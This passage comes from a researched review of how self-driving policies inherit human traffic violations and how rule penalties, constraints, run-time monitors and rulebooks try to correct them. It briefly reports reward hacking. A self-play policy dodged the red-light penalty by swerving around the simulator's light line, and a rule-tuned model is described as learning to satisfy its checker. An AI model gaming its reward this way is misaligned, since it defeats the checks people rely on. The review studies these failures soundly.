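*OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) restores the intermediate cases by including every demonstration with a high enough reward in the unlabeled set, whatever its safety cost. It again uses 50 non-preferred demonstrations.

OSIL trains its cost network with two losses at once. A contrastive loss makes the network represent actions from the same five-step segment similarly, so that it learns how behavior unfolds over time. A preference loss pushes the cost of a non-preferred segment above that of an unlabeled one. Some unlabeled segments are bad too, so the comparison is sometimes wrong, but it is right on average as long as the unlabeled set is safer overall.

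The policy update differs more from SafeMIL's. Instead of reweighting the demonstrations, OSIL clones them all equally and adds a penalty for expected future cost:

minimize over π:  −E[log π(a|s)] + α E[Q(s, π(s))]

Here s is the situation and a is the recorded action. Q is a second network, called a critic, that estimates how much cost will follow from an action. The penalty's strength α rises when the policy's choices look costlier than the recorded ones and falls when they look safer. (It isn't the share α in SafeDICE.)

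In principle, this penalty could teach a policy to stop more often than any modest reweighting would, because it acts directly on the policy's actions. But the critic learns only from recorded behavior, so if nobody stopped at a certain kind of junction, its estimate for a full stop there would be a guess.

The OSIL experiments used the same six tasks. Averaged across them, OSIL's safety cost was nearly 2.8 times better than the best comparison method's, with similar rewards. SafeDICE did about as well as plain cloning on most of the tasks, probably because the data no longer split neatly into good and bad. OSIL wasn't compared with SafeMIL, so the results don't show which of these two newer methods is better.

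On the circle task, OSIL gradually became less safe as Burnwal and colleagues reduced the number of non-preferred demonstrations from 50 to 20, 10 and 5. OSIL still beat the other methods when 20% of the labels were wrong. However, when they chose non-preferred demonstrations that showed poor task performance as well as unsafe behavior, none of the methods learned a safe policy. There are many ways to do a task badly, and a small set of demonstrations can't cover them all. A set of bad driving demonstrations that mixed rolling stops with missed turns and stalled engines might cause the same problem.

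Both papers mention people running red lights as a possible source of non-preferred demonstrations, but neither they nor SafeDICE tested their methods on real human violations. The speed-limited robots are the closest match, because exceeding the limit helps them do the task, just as speeding helps a driver arrive sooner. A more direct test would label some recorded rolling stops, hide the labels on the rest, and count the trained agent's full stops at new junctions. The labeled and unlabeled recordings should come from the same junctions, so that the network can't learn to penalize the location instead of the rolling stop.

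### Ranking demonstrations by a formal rule

A developer who can write the rule down can rank demonstrations instead of sorting them into good and bad. *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (2021) ranks them by how much they satisfy or break a formal rule. At a stop sign, a driver who stopped would rank highest, and one who nearly stopped would rank above one who rolled through at 2 meters per second.

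The method gives the states in each demonstration a reward r based on its margin, then combines the rewards:

R = Σⱼ rank(dⱼ) · r_dⱼ

where dⱼ is the j-th demonstration and the best one has the highest rank. After normalizing R, the method uses it to train the robot. Demonstrations that break a rule contribute negative rewards, so the robot doesn't treat the best of several violations as correct. This makes the approach less dependent on what most people do than weighted cloning, where the weights only change the proportions of recorded behavior. But the formula assigns rewards only to states that appear in the demonstrations, so it gives no guidance about a full stop that nobody made.

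Bogdoll and colleagues noted in 2022 that researchers had tried this kind of rule-based learning only in small experiments of their own design, not on real driving data. In real logs, map errors and sensor noise could easily change the ranking of drivers who nearly stopped.

### Estimating quality without labels or rules

Some methods try to identify the better demonstrations from the data alone. One method trains an ordinary policy, then trains a second policy, weighting each recorded action by the probability that the first policy gives it. Unusual actions, which are often mistakes, therefore get little weight. Xu, Zhan and colleagues describe this method as a special case of weighted cloning.

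This changes the proportions as sampling at a temperature of 0.5 does. At an empty junction where 20% of drivers stop, the share of full stops falls to about 6%, and a second round, with weights from the new policy, reduces it to about 1.5%. If 80% of drivers stopped, the same two rounds would raise the share to 94% and then 98.5%. The method strengthens whatever the majority does, so it works only if most demonstrations are good. In the experiments by Xu, Zhan and colleagues, where most of the data was poor, it usually did worse than plain cloning.

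Another approach, described in *Self-Imitation Learning from Demonstrations* (2022), gives more weight to consistent demonstrations, on the theory that skilled people behave alike and unskilled people make varied mistakes. This is reasonable for a difficult task such as flying a helicopter, but rolling through a stop sign isn't a failure of skill. Experienced drivers do it smoothly and in much the same way, while drivers who stop may wait for different lengths of time, so the method could well favor the rolling stops.

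These methods cannot fix the problem, however refined they are, if they use only how common or consistent each action is. For example, two towns could have identical driving logs in which 80% of drivers roll through a certain kind of junction and 20% stop. The first town has stop signs at these junctions and the second has yield signs, but the logs don't record the signs. A method that uses only the logs must give both towns the same weights, even though rolling through an empty junction is illegal in the first town and legal in the second.

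## Rules as rewards in training and as checks on the planned path

A developer who writes down the traffic rule can train one policy for both towns, because the rule requires a full stop at a stop sign but not at a yield sign. A program that checks the rule can penalize violations during training, and it can check each path the finished car plans before the car drives it.

### Adding a rule penalty to imitation

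The simplest training objective adds a penalty to the imitation loss:

minimize over θ:  L_imit(θ) + λ V(θ)

L_imit is the average penalty from ordinary cloning. V is the rate or severity of violations in the policy's own driving, and λ sets the weight given to V.

The rule penalty has to outweigh the pull of the human data. Suppose again that 20% of drivers stop at an empty junction and 80% roll, and that the policy stops with probability q. If each rolling stop costs λ, training minimizes

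−0.2 log q − 0.8 log(1 − q) + λ(1 − q)

Setting the derivative to zero gives the λ needed to reach a chosen q:

λ = 0.8/(1 − q) − 0.2/q

A λ of 1 raises the share of full stops only from 20% to 45%. The table lists the λ needed for higher shares, including for the case where only 0.5% of drivers stop fully, the figure Tesla has claimed.

| Full stops by the trained policy | λ if 20% of drivers stop | λ if 0.5% of drivers stop |
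|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 95% | 15.8 | 19.9 |
| 99% | 79.8 | 99.5 |

Full stops are rare in the logs, which raised the weight needed for reweighting about 50-fold. This rarity makes little difference to the penalty, which applies to what the policy does and doesn't rely on giving extra weight to the few recorded stops.

The policy does have to try stopping, though, because reinforcement learning works by making the tried actions that earn more reward more likely. Suppose the policy tries four actions at each junction and training compares their rewards. If the policy makes a full stop 20% of the time, there is a 59% chance that at least one of the four is a full stop. If it makes one 0.5% of the time, the chance is 2%. When all four are rolling stops with the same penalty, the comparison does not make full stops more likely.

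A penalty that grows with speed helps because a slow roll then scores better than a fast one, but a penalty that is too weak only makes the violations slower. For example, the policy trained on squared error crosses the line at 4 mph. A penalty of λ for each mph reduces its speed to 4 − λ/2, so it rolls at 2 mph when λ is 4 and stops only when λ reaches 8.

### Setting a limit on violations

Choosing λ is awkward because it compares two unlike things, a broken rule and a departure from human driving. The constrained version asks the developer for a maximum violation rate d instead:

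minimize over θ:  L_imit(θ)  subject to  V(θ) ≤ d

Training usually handles the limit with a multiplier μ, which takes the place of λ and changes as training goes on:

μ ← max(0, μ + η(V(θ) − d))

The step size η controls how fast μ moves. While the policy breaks the rule more often than d, the multiplier rises and violations cost more. If violations fall below the limit, it shrinks and imitation regains influence. With 20% of drivers stopping and a limit of 5%, μ would settle at about 15.8, the value in the table. (OSIL adjusts its penalty in a similar way, but with a cost learned from bad examples.)

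In this example, the policy would never meet a limit of zero, because the logs contain rolling stops and the imitation loss grows without bound as the policy's probability of rolling approaches zero. μ would therefore keep rising.

The limit also applies to an average, and the rate of remaining violations will vary between situations. With the New Zealand stopping rates and a multiplier of 15.8, the policy would roll through stop signs about 5% of the time at empty junctions and 2% when there is cross-traffic. That may be acceptable for stop signs, but for a rule about pedestrians, a developer might want a separate limit for each kind of situation.

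### Early penalties for crashes

The first methods to combine imitation with penalties mostly did not cover traffic law. Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe reward-augmented imitation learning, in which a simulated driver earns reward for resembling recorded drivers and receives a penalty R for hitting another vehicle or leaving the road. The penalty for braking harder than 3 m/s² is half as large. If several penalties apply at once, only the largest counts. A smoother version starts penalizing the driver half a meter before the edge of the road, as a warning.

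On a simulated Los Angeles highway, the penalties reduced all three problems, and the simulated cars also stayed closer to the recorded ones. The penalties conflicted little with imitating human drivers, because people rarely crash or drive off the road. But a penalty for rolling stops would conflict with what most of the recorded drivers did.

Waymo researchers applied the idea to much more data. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained on more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco with the objective

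maximize over π:  E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)] + λ E[log π(a|s)]

The first term is the total reward, with later rewards discounted by γ. The second is the usual imitation term, so λ here is the weight on copying people. The reward R depends only on distance from other objects and from the road's edge.

On the hardest 1% of test scenes, the combined policy crashed or left the road in 2.59% of runs, compared with 5.79% for cloning and 4.33% for reinforcement learning alone. It also made less progress than cloning over the full test set, covering 88% of the distance that the human drivers did, compared with 98% for cloning.

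Lu and colleagues relied on the imitation term to teach traffic rules, and they attribute a few of the policy's failures to that choice. But their analysis counted a red-light violation only if it led to a collision, so the policy could have inherited any number of harmless rolling stops without affecting these results.

### Fine-tuning on the UK Highway Code

Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, put traffic rules into the reward itself. They started with a model that takes a camera image and a text description of the car's state, and outputs throttle and steering. After cloning it on about 20,000 images from the CARLA simulator, they refined it in five steps:

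1. A separate vision-language model labels the scene, noting for example a wet road or a pedestrian waiting to cross.
2. The driving model produces four slightly different commands.
3. A simple motion model projects where each command would take the car.
4. A rule program gives each command +1 for every applicable rule it satisfies and −1 for every one it breaks. It averages these, adds a small bonus for compliance, and subtracts the squared difference from the demonstrator's command.
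5. Training makes the better commands in the group more likely.

The rules cover speed, following distance and yielding. The speed rule applies the lowest of four limits, set by the road layout, nearby road users, weather and visibility.

The reward gives the rules a lot of influence. If only one rule applies, satisfying it instead of breaking it adds 2.05 points. Throttle runs from 0 to 1, so changing the throttle alone adds at most 1 point to the imitation penalty, and satisfying the rule that way always raises the total reward. If all three rules apply, fixing one violation adds only about 0.68 points, and the penalty for a large change in throttle could be greater.

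The best of the three training methods raised the overall pass rate from 92.9% to 97.6%. The table gives each rule's score in cases where the rule applied, from −1 if it was always broken to 1 if it was always satisfied.

| Rule | After cloning | After rule-guided training |
|---|---|---|
| Safe speed | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Following distance | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Yielding | −1.00 | 1.00 |

On icy roads, compliance with the speed rules rose from 43.6% to 100%. On clear, wet and winding roads, the cloned model had already complied every time. Dagda and colleagues conclude that the demonstrations themselves did not always follow the rules.

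That would mean the agent inherited its speeding on icy roads from the demonstrator, which was a rule-based program rather than a person. The program adjusted its speed for red lights and obstacles ahead, and the researchers don't mention any adjustment for ice. They also don't report how often the program itself passed the check, which would show whether the speeding was inherited.

It is unclear where the icy scenes came from. The researchers collected the driving data in clear and rainy weather, and the vision-language model labeled the road surfaces, so some "icy" scenes may be mislabeled wet roads. The same labels and rule program determined both the training reward and the test result. A score of 100% therefore shows that the driving model learned to satisfy the checker. It doesn't show that the model drives safely on ice, especially since the motion model leaves out tire slip.

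The yielding check is also lenient because it only requires the car to begin slowing down for a pedestrian. A car that braked briefly and then drove across the pedestrian's path could pass the check.

The improvement in yielding also depended on the speed and distance rules. When the researchers removed the yielding rule from the reward, yielding violations rose from 0% to 6.1%. Removing the speed rule raised them to 5.4%, and removing the distance rule raised them to 4.4%. This may be because all three rules reward slowing down, and a model that brakes more often will pass more yielding checks. The best model braked in 38.7% of its straight-ahead decisions, compared with about 30% for the models from the other two methods. Scenes where braking was unnecessary, like the controls in the flywheel experiments, would help test this explanation. A closed-loop test would also help, since every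 result comes from recorded images.

### A red-light reward in DriveZero

In *DriveZero* (2026), Hao He, Chengcheng Hu and colleagues at the carmaker Xiaomi trained a policy from scratch by reinforcement learning in simulated versions of real scenes, instead of having it copy human paths. The human logs supplied the starting positions, the places to reach and some of the surrounding traffic. A second model then learned from camera images to copy the first one's paths.

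The reward penalizes collisions and leaving the road, gives a bonus for reaching the goal, and includes a driving-quality score that is the product of six factors. These factors include speeding but not traffic lights.

In a separate, smaller training setup, the researchers tested what a red-light reward would do. They compared two policies that both received the state of the lights as an input:

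| | No red-light reward | Red-light reward |
|---|---|---|
| Red-light violation rate | 3.88% | 2.03% |
| nuPlan score, ordinary scenes (Val14) | 94.29 / 93.19 | 93.08 / 91.35 |
| nuPlan score, hard scenes | 84.85 / 85.65 | 81.71 / 82.96 |
| nuPlan score, random scenes | 93.79 / 93.09 | 92.36 / 91.79 |

The first score in each pair was measured with other cars replaying their recorded movements, and the second with cars that react. All six scores fell. The nuPlan benchmark doesn't score traffic-light violations, so the policy got no credit for running fewer red lights. A developer choosing by score would have picked the policy that broke the law nearly twice as often.

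The size of the drop is uncertain. Another policy in the same setup, which also had the light input and no red-light reward, scored 88.35 on the hard scenes with replayed traffic, 3.5 points above the 84.85 in the table. That gap is larger than any of the six drops. The two runs may have differed in some unstated setting, but if they didn't, chance differences between training runs could account for much of the drop. The researchers don't break the scores down, so it isn't clear whether the car made less progress, stopped needlessly or drove worse in some other way.

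The violation rate counts only scenes in which the recorded human obeyed the light, following the same principle as NAVSIM's human-reference filter. This leaves out any junction where the human ran the light, so the rates don't measure violations in the places where people are most tempted to run it.

The Xiaomi team's main policy has no red-light reward. The camera model that learned from it set a record of 57.1 on NAVSIM version 2's two-stage test. In the first stage, it scored 99.3% on the traffic-light component, the same as the baseline that ignores lights.

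### Driving without human data

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* gives good evidence that removing people from the training data doesn't solve the problem of cars learning to roll through stop signs. Its policy learned among copies of itself on a map of Tartu, Estonia.

The researchers chose not to penalize crossing a stop line because their map doesn't distinguish stop signs from yield signs, and yield signs are much more common in Tartu. To find out whether the policy used the lines anyway, they built 63 scenes in which a car on a side road and a car on the main road would collide if neither slowed. No cars collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases, although it had priority. When the researchers hid the stop lines and ran the scenes again, the outcome changed in one of the 63, so there is no evidence that the policy used the lines.

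In CARLA, which does penalize running stop signs, the researchers watched recordings of 117 violations. In 62% of them, the car had no other vehicle to deal with. In 24%, the car did stop for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. The other 14% were dangerous failures to stop. The policy therefore mostly treated stop signs much as human drivers do, without ever having observed one. A reward for progress and a penalty for crashing are enough to produce a rolling stop.

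The car was just as inconsistent in yielding to pedestrians. When a pedestrian was already crossing, the car stopped before the crosswalk in 14% of cases, drove across in front of them in 15%, and passed behind them in the remaining 71%.

The policy was penalized for running red lights, but it sometimes avoided the penalty. The simulator represented each light as a colored line across the incoming lane. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that the researchers examined, the car swerved into the oncoming lane, drove around the end of the line and entered the junction on red without being penalized. (Most of the others were counted because CARLA also penalizes a car that has crossed the line but hasn't fully entered the junction when the light changes.) The researchers suggest also penalizing the car for driving through the junction itself on red.

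But Gigaflow, an earlier and larger self-play system, ran almost no stop signs or red lights on the same CARLA routes. The Tartu researchers found the Gigaflow paper's description of the stop-line reward contradictory, so they couldn't tell whether a penalty explains the difference.

### Checking a path before driving it

A run-time check can catch violations that remain after training, whatever caused them. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes the basic arrangement. The planner proposes a path, and a monitor checks it against formal rules. If the path breaks a rule, the system rejects the plan or a safety supervisor takes over.

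The monitor must first determine which rules apply. Yu and colleagues give each rule a trigger, such as approaching a junction, and check the rule only when its trigger is met. They also distinguish monitors by the information they use. A monitor that uses only the car's past and present motion can report a rolling stop after it happens. The kind they built uses the planned path, so it can flag the rolling stop in advance. A third kind also uses predictions of what other road users will do, which gives the earliest warning but makes the result depend on how accurate they are.

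Suppose the planned path crosses a stop line at 2 meters per second. If the threshold is 0.2 meters per second, the path's margin is −1.8, so it fails the check. The car then has three options.

A check on the planned path can reject the path and switch to a simpler fallback controller, which might just brake. It can repair the path by keeping the steering and changing the speed. Or it can re-rank the paths the policy has proposed and choose a different one.

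Repair works only if the check comes early enough. Stopping from speed v within a distance s requires a constant deceleration of

a = v² / 2s

At 10 meters per second, a car 25 meters from the line needs to brake at 2 m/s² to stop there, which is comfortable. If the monitor doesn't flag the path until the car is 10 meters away, the car needs to brake at 5 m/s², which could alarm the passengers and the driver behind.

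Re-ranking works only if at least one of the proposed paths is legal, so it helps less when the agent has inherited a stronger habit of breaking the rule. If each of 16 paths has a 20% chance of including a full stop, at least one almost certainly will. If each has a 0.5% chance, the probability that at least one will is only about 8%.

The Xiaomi team measured the effect of re-ranking on its main policy. At each step, the car samples up to 64 possible actions, simulates one second of driving after each, and scores the results with the training reward and an estimate of later reward. It keeps its usual choice unless another action beats it by a set margin. With eight actions, the average nuPlan score rose from 93.01 to 93.12, and with 64 it rose to 93.57. The gains are small, and because the reward doesn't include traffic lights, the search can't reject a path for running a red one.

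*AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a system that combines rejection and repair. A rule-based verifier checks the proposed path, and if the path fails, a recovery planner proposes another, which must pass the same check. The verifier relies mainly on a score derived from the one in NAVSIM's first version. That score covers neither stop signs nor traffic lights, so a rolling stop would pass unless the verifier's additional route and execution checks caught it.

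Another kind of monitor compares the planned path with the driving model's own written description of its intended maneuver. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) checks whether the two match. This could catch a model that writes "stop at the line" and plans to roll through. But a model that has inherited the habit of rolling through might well write "slow down and proceed", and its path would then pass the check.

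*REINS* (2026) describes a system that proposes new driving rules while driving in a highway simulator and simulates the consequences of each rule before accepting it. Over 1,000 episodes, the system made roughly 39,000 proposals, and the simulation check rejected 18.0% of them. Nearly all of the accepted proposals duplicated existing rules, leaving 57 new ones. The researchers judged 54 of these consistent with driving guidelines.

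The system also simulates every action before carrying it out. Cars still crashed in 5.4% of episodes in which at least one of the new rules came into play, and in 5.8% of the others. The new rules evidently did not make crashes more common, but checking every action did not prevent every collision. These rules were guidelines for safe highway driving, and a system for stop signs would have to interpret a legal rule correctly as well as predict motion.

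### Ranking rules that conflict

Sometimes every available path breaks a rule, and a monitor that can only accept or reject paths can't choose among them. A rulebook solves this by ranking the rules by priority. The planner measures how badly each path violates each rule, then compares paths on the highest-ranked rule first and moves to the next rule only if there is a tie.

Esterle and colleagues point out that two German traffic rules contradict each other where a lane ends. Traffic on the main carriageway of a motorway has the right of way, but drivers are also supposed to merge in turn, and the law doesn't say that merging in turn is an exception to the right of way. A merging driver can't force their way in, and if there is a crash, the two drivers often share the blame.

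Suppose the car is in the lane that ends and is next in turn to merge. A developer could rank safe distance first, merging in turn second and right of way third. In the table, 1 marks a violation.

| Path | Safe distance | Merging in turn | Right of way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge into a gap that the other driver has left | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Wait | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Merge although there is no gap | 1 | 0 | 1 |

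If the other driver leaves a gap, the car merges, because merging and waiting score equally on safe distance, the top rule, and merging scores better on the second rule. If there is no gap, merging would break the top rule, so the car waits. This is roughly what the courts expect.

A weighted sum of penalties can't guarantee the same behavior as a strict ranking, under which no amount of delay can outweigh an unsafe gap. If the sum deducts 10 points for an unsafe gap and 1 point for each second of delay, the car will force its way in after waiting more than ten seconds.

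Under a strict ranking, a tiny difference on one rule can outweigh all the rules below it. If one path leaves a centimeter less than the safe distance and another leaves exactly enough, the planner must choose the second even if it breaks every lower rule. A centimeter is well within sensor error, so a practical rulebook needs to treat small differences as ties. A developer may also leave two rules unranked when neither clearly matters more, but the planner then needs another way to choose between them. Someone must still decide which rules should yield to which, and that is harder than applying the ranking.

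### How run-time checks fail

A monitor can't enforce a sign that the car hasn't detected. If the car misses 2% of stop signs and its policy rolls through 80% of empty junctions, a perfect check still leaves rolling stops at 1.6% of those junctions. That is a big improvement, but the remaining failures will cluster at the same few junctions, where a tree or a bend always hides the sign.

A map can supply signs that are hidden from the car, but it can also be wrong or too coarse. The Tartu map doesn't distinguish stop signs from yield signs, so a monitor using it would have to require a full stop at every yield sign or allow rolling at every stop sign. Esterle and colleagues' rules depend on the car already having the speed limit and the type of each lane, so an error in either could make the monitor reject a legal path or approve an illegal one.

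False alarms matter more on the road than in a training set. If a filter mistakes a green light for red, the developer loses a recording, but the same mistake in a run-time check makes the car brake at a green light with traffic behind it. Most of the apparent red-light running in the Waymo data disappeared when Yan and colleagues corrected the light labels, so a car whose live information was as unreliable as the original labels would often stop at green lights.

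*REINS* accepts this kind of error by design. A proposed rule must satisfy every condition throughout the simulated future, so mistakes in the motion model mostly cause the system to reject good rules instead of accepting bad ones. *REINS* describes this as reducing availability rather than safety. That is reasonable when the system is deciding whether to add a rule to its memory, but a moving car that rejects every path still has to do something, and braking isn't always safe. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, a policy trained without human data slowed down in the middle of an intersection and another car hit it from behind.

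Some rules would exclude every path in ordinary traffic if they were conditions on the planned path. For example, no car in a traffic jam could meet the minimum-speed rule in Yu and colleagues' monitor. The researchers also warn that an earlier method for judging right of way was so strict that it could cause excessive yielding and congestion, and they note that Chinese law requires drivers not to "hinder" others but doesn't define the word.

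A monitor that forbids crossing a solid center line would also leave a car waiting behind a parked truck, perhaps for an hour. A rulebook that ranks the line below making progress would let the car pass once the oncoming lane is clear. The car must also be able to finish the maneuver. On the CARLA routes, the self-play policy, which had no run-time check, sometimes pulled out to pass a vehicle and met another one coming the other way. Both braked in time but then stayed stopped.

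## Which violations an agent should copy

A rulebook can let a car cross a solid line to pass a parked truck, but someone first has to decide that passing the truck justifies crossing the line and that saving two seconds doesn't justify rolling through a stop sign. NHTSA and the British government want automated cars to obey traffic law. Some researchers, and Tesla in the case of speeding, want cars to break traffic rules about as much as the drivers around them do. Others would allow a violation only for a specific reason, such as an obstacle in the car's lane.

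### The case for strict compliance

NHTSA gave one reason for the 2022 recall of Tesla's rolling-stop feature: failing to stop at a stop sign "can increase the risk of a crash". Tesla accepted in its report that the feature might increase that risk. Musk nevertheless wrote on Twitter that "there were no safety issues", according to Insurance Journal (2022).

Neither NHTSA nor Tesla put a number on the risk. Tesla knew of no crashes, but it didn't report how many rolling stops its cars had made. If n rolling stops produce no crashes, the true crash rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence). A million rolling stops without a crash would be compatible with one crash per 330,000 stops. The feature also worked only at slow, quiet all-way stops with a human supervising, so even a long record without crashes would be weak evidence about the rolling stops that people make elsewhere.

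Crash reports from human drivers don't settle the question either. A report that a driver "failed to stop" could describe a 3 mph roll or a car that never slowed down. Comparing crashes per rolling stop with crashes per full stop would be better, but drivers mostly roll when the junction looks safe, so a simple comparison would make rolling look safer than it is.

Another argument for strictness is that a risk too small for one driver to notice becomes large when a whole fleet runs the same policy. Suppose rolling instead of stopping causes one extra crash in every 10 million approaches. A person who rolls through five stop signs a day for 50 years has less than a 1% chance of causing such a crash. A million cars that each roll through five a day would cause one every two days on average.

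A million people with the same habit would cause just as many crashes, though, so repetition alone doesn't make the fleet worse than the drivers it replaces. The fleet is worse if 80% of drivers roll through stops and cloning makes every car do it, which would mean 25% more rolling stops. It is also worse if all the cars share a blind spot, such as a failure to detect cyclists against a low sun, because every car would then roll toward them.

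Full stops also take up people's time. If each one takes two seconds longer than a roll, and stopping prevents one crash per 10 million approaches, then each prevented crash takes about 5,600 hours. If stopping prevents one crash per million approaches, it takes about 560 hours. The safety argument for stopping at empty junctions therefore depends heavily on the crash rate, which neither side has supplied.

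### The case for driving like everyone else

Bogdoll and colleagues argue that people bend traffic rules slightly to keep traffic moving, that others accept this, and that an automated car can disturb traffic if its designers ignore this behavior. They consider serious violations unacceptable. They measured how far drivers deviate from the rules, but didn't test whether a law-abiding car disturbs traffic or whether other people accept the deviations.

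Some rural drivers in workshops for the UK Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) thought that rigid rule-following by an automated car could frustrate the drivers behind it and provoke them into driving unsafely. The transport research organization TRL ran a simulator trial to test a similar hypothesis, that people might drive differently around cars they know to be cautious.

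The most concrete worry is that a driver will expect the car ahead to roll through a stop sign and rear-end it when it stops. At such low speeds, the damage would usually be minor. Suppose both cars are moving at 2 meters per second and the one in front stops dead. If the driver behind takes one second to react and then brakes at 3 m/s², they need about 2.7 meters to stop. A driver following more closely than that would hit the car in front, but at no more than 4.5 mph.

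Unexpected braking at higher speeds is more dangerous, but it often has nothing to do with obeying the law. No traffic rule required the slowdown that led to the rear-end crash in Lu and colleagues' example. A count of rear-end collisions involving automated cars would need to separate stops the law required from needless ones before anyone could use it as evidence against strict compliance.

Waymo's overall record suggests that any such collisions haven't outweighed the safety benefits of automation. The UK government's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026) cites Waymo research that found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers over 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. It also cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims.

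These totals don't isolate rear-end collisions, though. Minor ones may injure nobody, and the insurance figures could miss those the other driver's insurer paid for. Waymo's cars could also be safer because they are never drunk or distracted, whether or not they follow every rule.

### Cyclists who may legally roll

Idaho has let cyclists treat stop signs as yield signs since 1982, and at least seven other states have passed similar laws since 2017. Researchers at Oregon State University tested how people behave under such a law by linking a bicycle simulator to a car simulator, so that a cyclist and a driver could meet at the same virtual four-way stop. Sixty people took part in pairs, and each pair went through 16 encounters.

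After the researchers explained the law, cyclists preferred yielding to stopping and got through the junction faster. Drivers approached at the same speed as before or more slowly. The researchers concluded that the law doesn't lead either group to act unsafely. The study took place in a simulator and didn't measure crashes on the road.

Little of the case for letting cyclists roll through stop signs carries over to cars. A car weighs about 20 times as much as a bicycle and its rider, so at the same speed it has about 20 times the kinetic energy, and most of the danger falls on other people. Cyclists also have no roof pillars blocking their view, and they gain more from rolling because they have to pedal to regain lost speed.

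The cyclists in the study were also obeying the law, and the drivers had learned what to expect from them. David Hurwitz, who led the study, says drivers tend to be more aggressive toward cyclists they believe are breaking the law. If people react to automated cars the same way, an illegal rolling stop could cause friction that a legal one would not. The study therefore gives some support for testing a law that lets cars make rolling stops, but very little for letting them do so while it is illegal.

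### Exceptions that need a reason

Requiring a justification for each violation could let a car pass a parked truck without also copying everyone else's speeding.

*Mind the Gaps* (Sartor, Wyner and Contissa, 2025) implements a small version of this idea using the junction rules in the UK's Highway Code. Simulated traffic cameras flag any vehicle that enters a junction on red, and a separate program checks whether the rules gave that vehicle permission. If they did, the violation is "mitigated" and carries no penalty. Otherwise, it is "punishable". An ordinary car is penalized for entering on red, but an ambulance isn't, as long as it doesn't directly cause a crash.

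Sartor and colleagues point out that a person caught speeding can explain afterward that they were handling a medical emergency, but an automated car has no driver to decide whether to speed, so its developers have to decide in advance how it will generally behave.

They therefore have to write the exceptions down, and some are much harder to write than others. An exception for ambulances is easy because a vehicle either is an ambulance or it isn't. An exception for passing an obstacle is harder because the car must judge whether the truck ahead has parked or is only waiting at a light, and whether the oncoming lane will stay clear long enough. If the car may cross the line after waiting ten seconds, it may try to overtake a queue of traffic, but if it must wait ten minutes, it will block the road. The simulation in *Mind the Gaps* has only three roads and assumes that every sensor reading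 is correct, so it doesn't test judgments like these.

Some exceptions are part of the law. Esterle and colleagues include the lawful reasons for passing on the right in the premise of their German rule, so a car that passes for one of those reasons does not violate the rule. The dispute is about cases the law does not exempt.

### What people do and what they approve of

Tennant, Stares and colleagues (2022), in *Driverless Futures*, surveyed 4,860 members of the British public in late 2021. They asked 992 of them about breaking the rules of the road:

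| Statement | Agree |
|---|---|
| Drivers sometimes need common sense as much as a rule book | 77% |
| Drivers sometimes have to break the rules | 42% |
| Breaking the Highway Code is sometimes necessary to make progress | 29% |
| Self-driving vehicles should always stick to the rules | 80% |
| If enough self-driving vehicles drive strictly by the rules, human drivers should too | 72% |

The 42% and 80% add up to 122%, so at least 22% of respondents must have agreed both that drivers sometimes have to break the rules and that self-driving vehicles never should. Many people therefore accept small violations from human drivers but not from machines, which weakens the argument that self-driving cars should copy these violations because people accept them.

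However, the questions were about rules in general, so someone picturing a car that runs a red light may answer differently from someone picturing one that does 32 mph in a 30 mph zone. Few respondents can have had experience with self-driving cars, and their views might change after a few weeks of driving behind one.

In the Department for Transport's workshops, with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, rural drivers expected an automated car to cross road markings when a safe maneuver required it, and not to be so cautious that it frustrated others. Rural non-drivers wanted it to obey the law except to avoid an accident. Participants generally agreed that arriving without incident doesn't make a driver "careful and competent" if they broke rules on the way. The workshops weren't designed to represent the whole population, but they show that people can distinguish acceptable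 violations from unacceptable ones when asked.

None of this can be learned from a driving log, which records where the car went and how fast, but not what the driver thought of it. A driver who rolls through a stop sign may be late for work and still believe everyone should stop. Another may stop only because a police car is behind. Sartor and colleagues note that people weigh the chance of getting caught, the size of the fine and the time they would save. When cameras cut speeding on Highway 119 in Boulder, drivers' opinions about speeding probably changed much less than their speeds did.

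Tesla's labelers judged the driving they watched by the standard of a five-star Uber driver, and some urban drivers in the workshops liked the idea of using passenger ratings to assess automated cars. But both approaches leave out the pedestrian at the crosswalk. A better study would show people a car making a full stop and a rolling stop at the same junction, and tell half of them that a person was driving and the other half that a computer was. Their answers would show which deviations people approve of and whether they hold machines to a different standard.

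### Learning tolerances and constraints from demonstrations

Researchers have tried to learn acceptable deviations directly from human driving. One way is to keep the formal rule but loosen it. If a path's margin ρ is negative when it breaks a rule, the car can accept any path with

ρ ≥ −δ

where δ is the tolerance. Bogdoll and colleagues describe earlier work that wrote traffic rules in signal temporal logic and set this tolerance by observing expert drivers. The aim was to get a car out of situations where strict rules left it stuck, and to make it drive more like a person. They also describe a rule-based planner that leaves its user to choose the permitted degree of violation, and they hoped that measurements of real driving could supply it.

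Measurements alone can't set the tolerance for speeding, because someone still has to decide how many drivers' speeds it should allow. In the Waymo data, 60% of freely moving drivers kept to the speed limit, so a tolerance that allowed only their speeds would be zero. A tolerance that allowed nearly all drivers' speeds would let the car exceed the limit by a third, which is about 87 mph on a 65 mph road.

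Suppose 20% of drivers stop fully at a stop sign and the rest roll through at 5 mph. Any tolerance that accepts the behavior of more than 20% of drivers has to permit the 5 mph roll. If the developer sets a single tolerance for all junctions, it will permit that roll even when another car is coming.

Constraint inference starts without a written rule and works out what drivers seem to be avoiding. Bogdoll and colleagues describe a project that extracted constraints from human paths and combined them with a simple cost function to plan a car's route. A common version of the method assumes that people choose paths with probability

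P(path | C) = exp(R(path)) / Z_C

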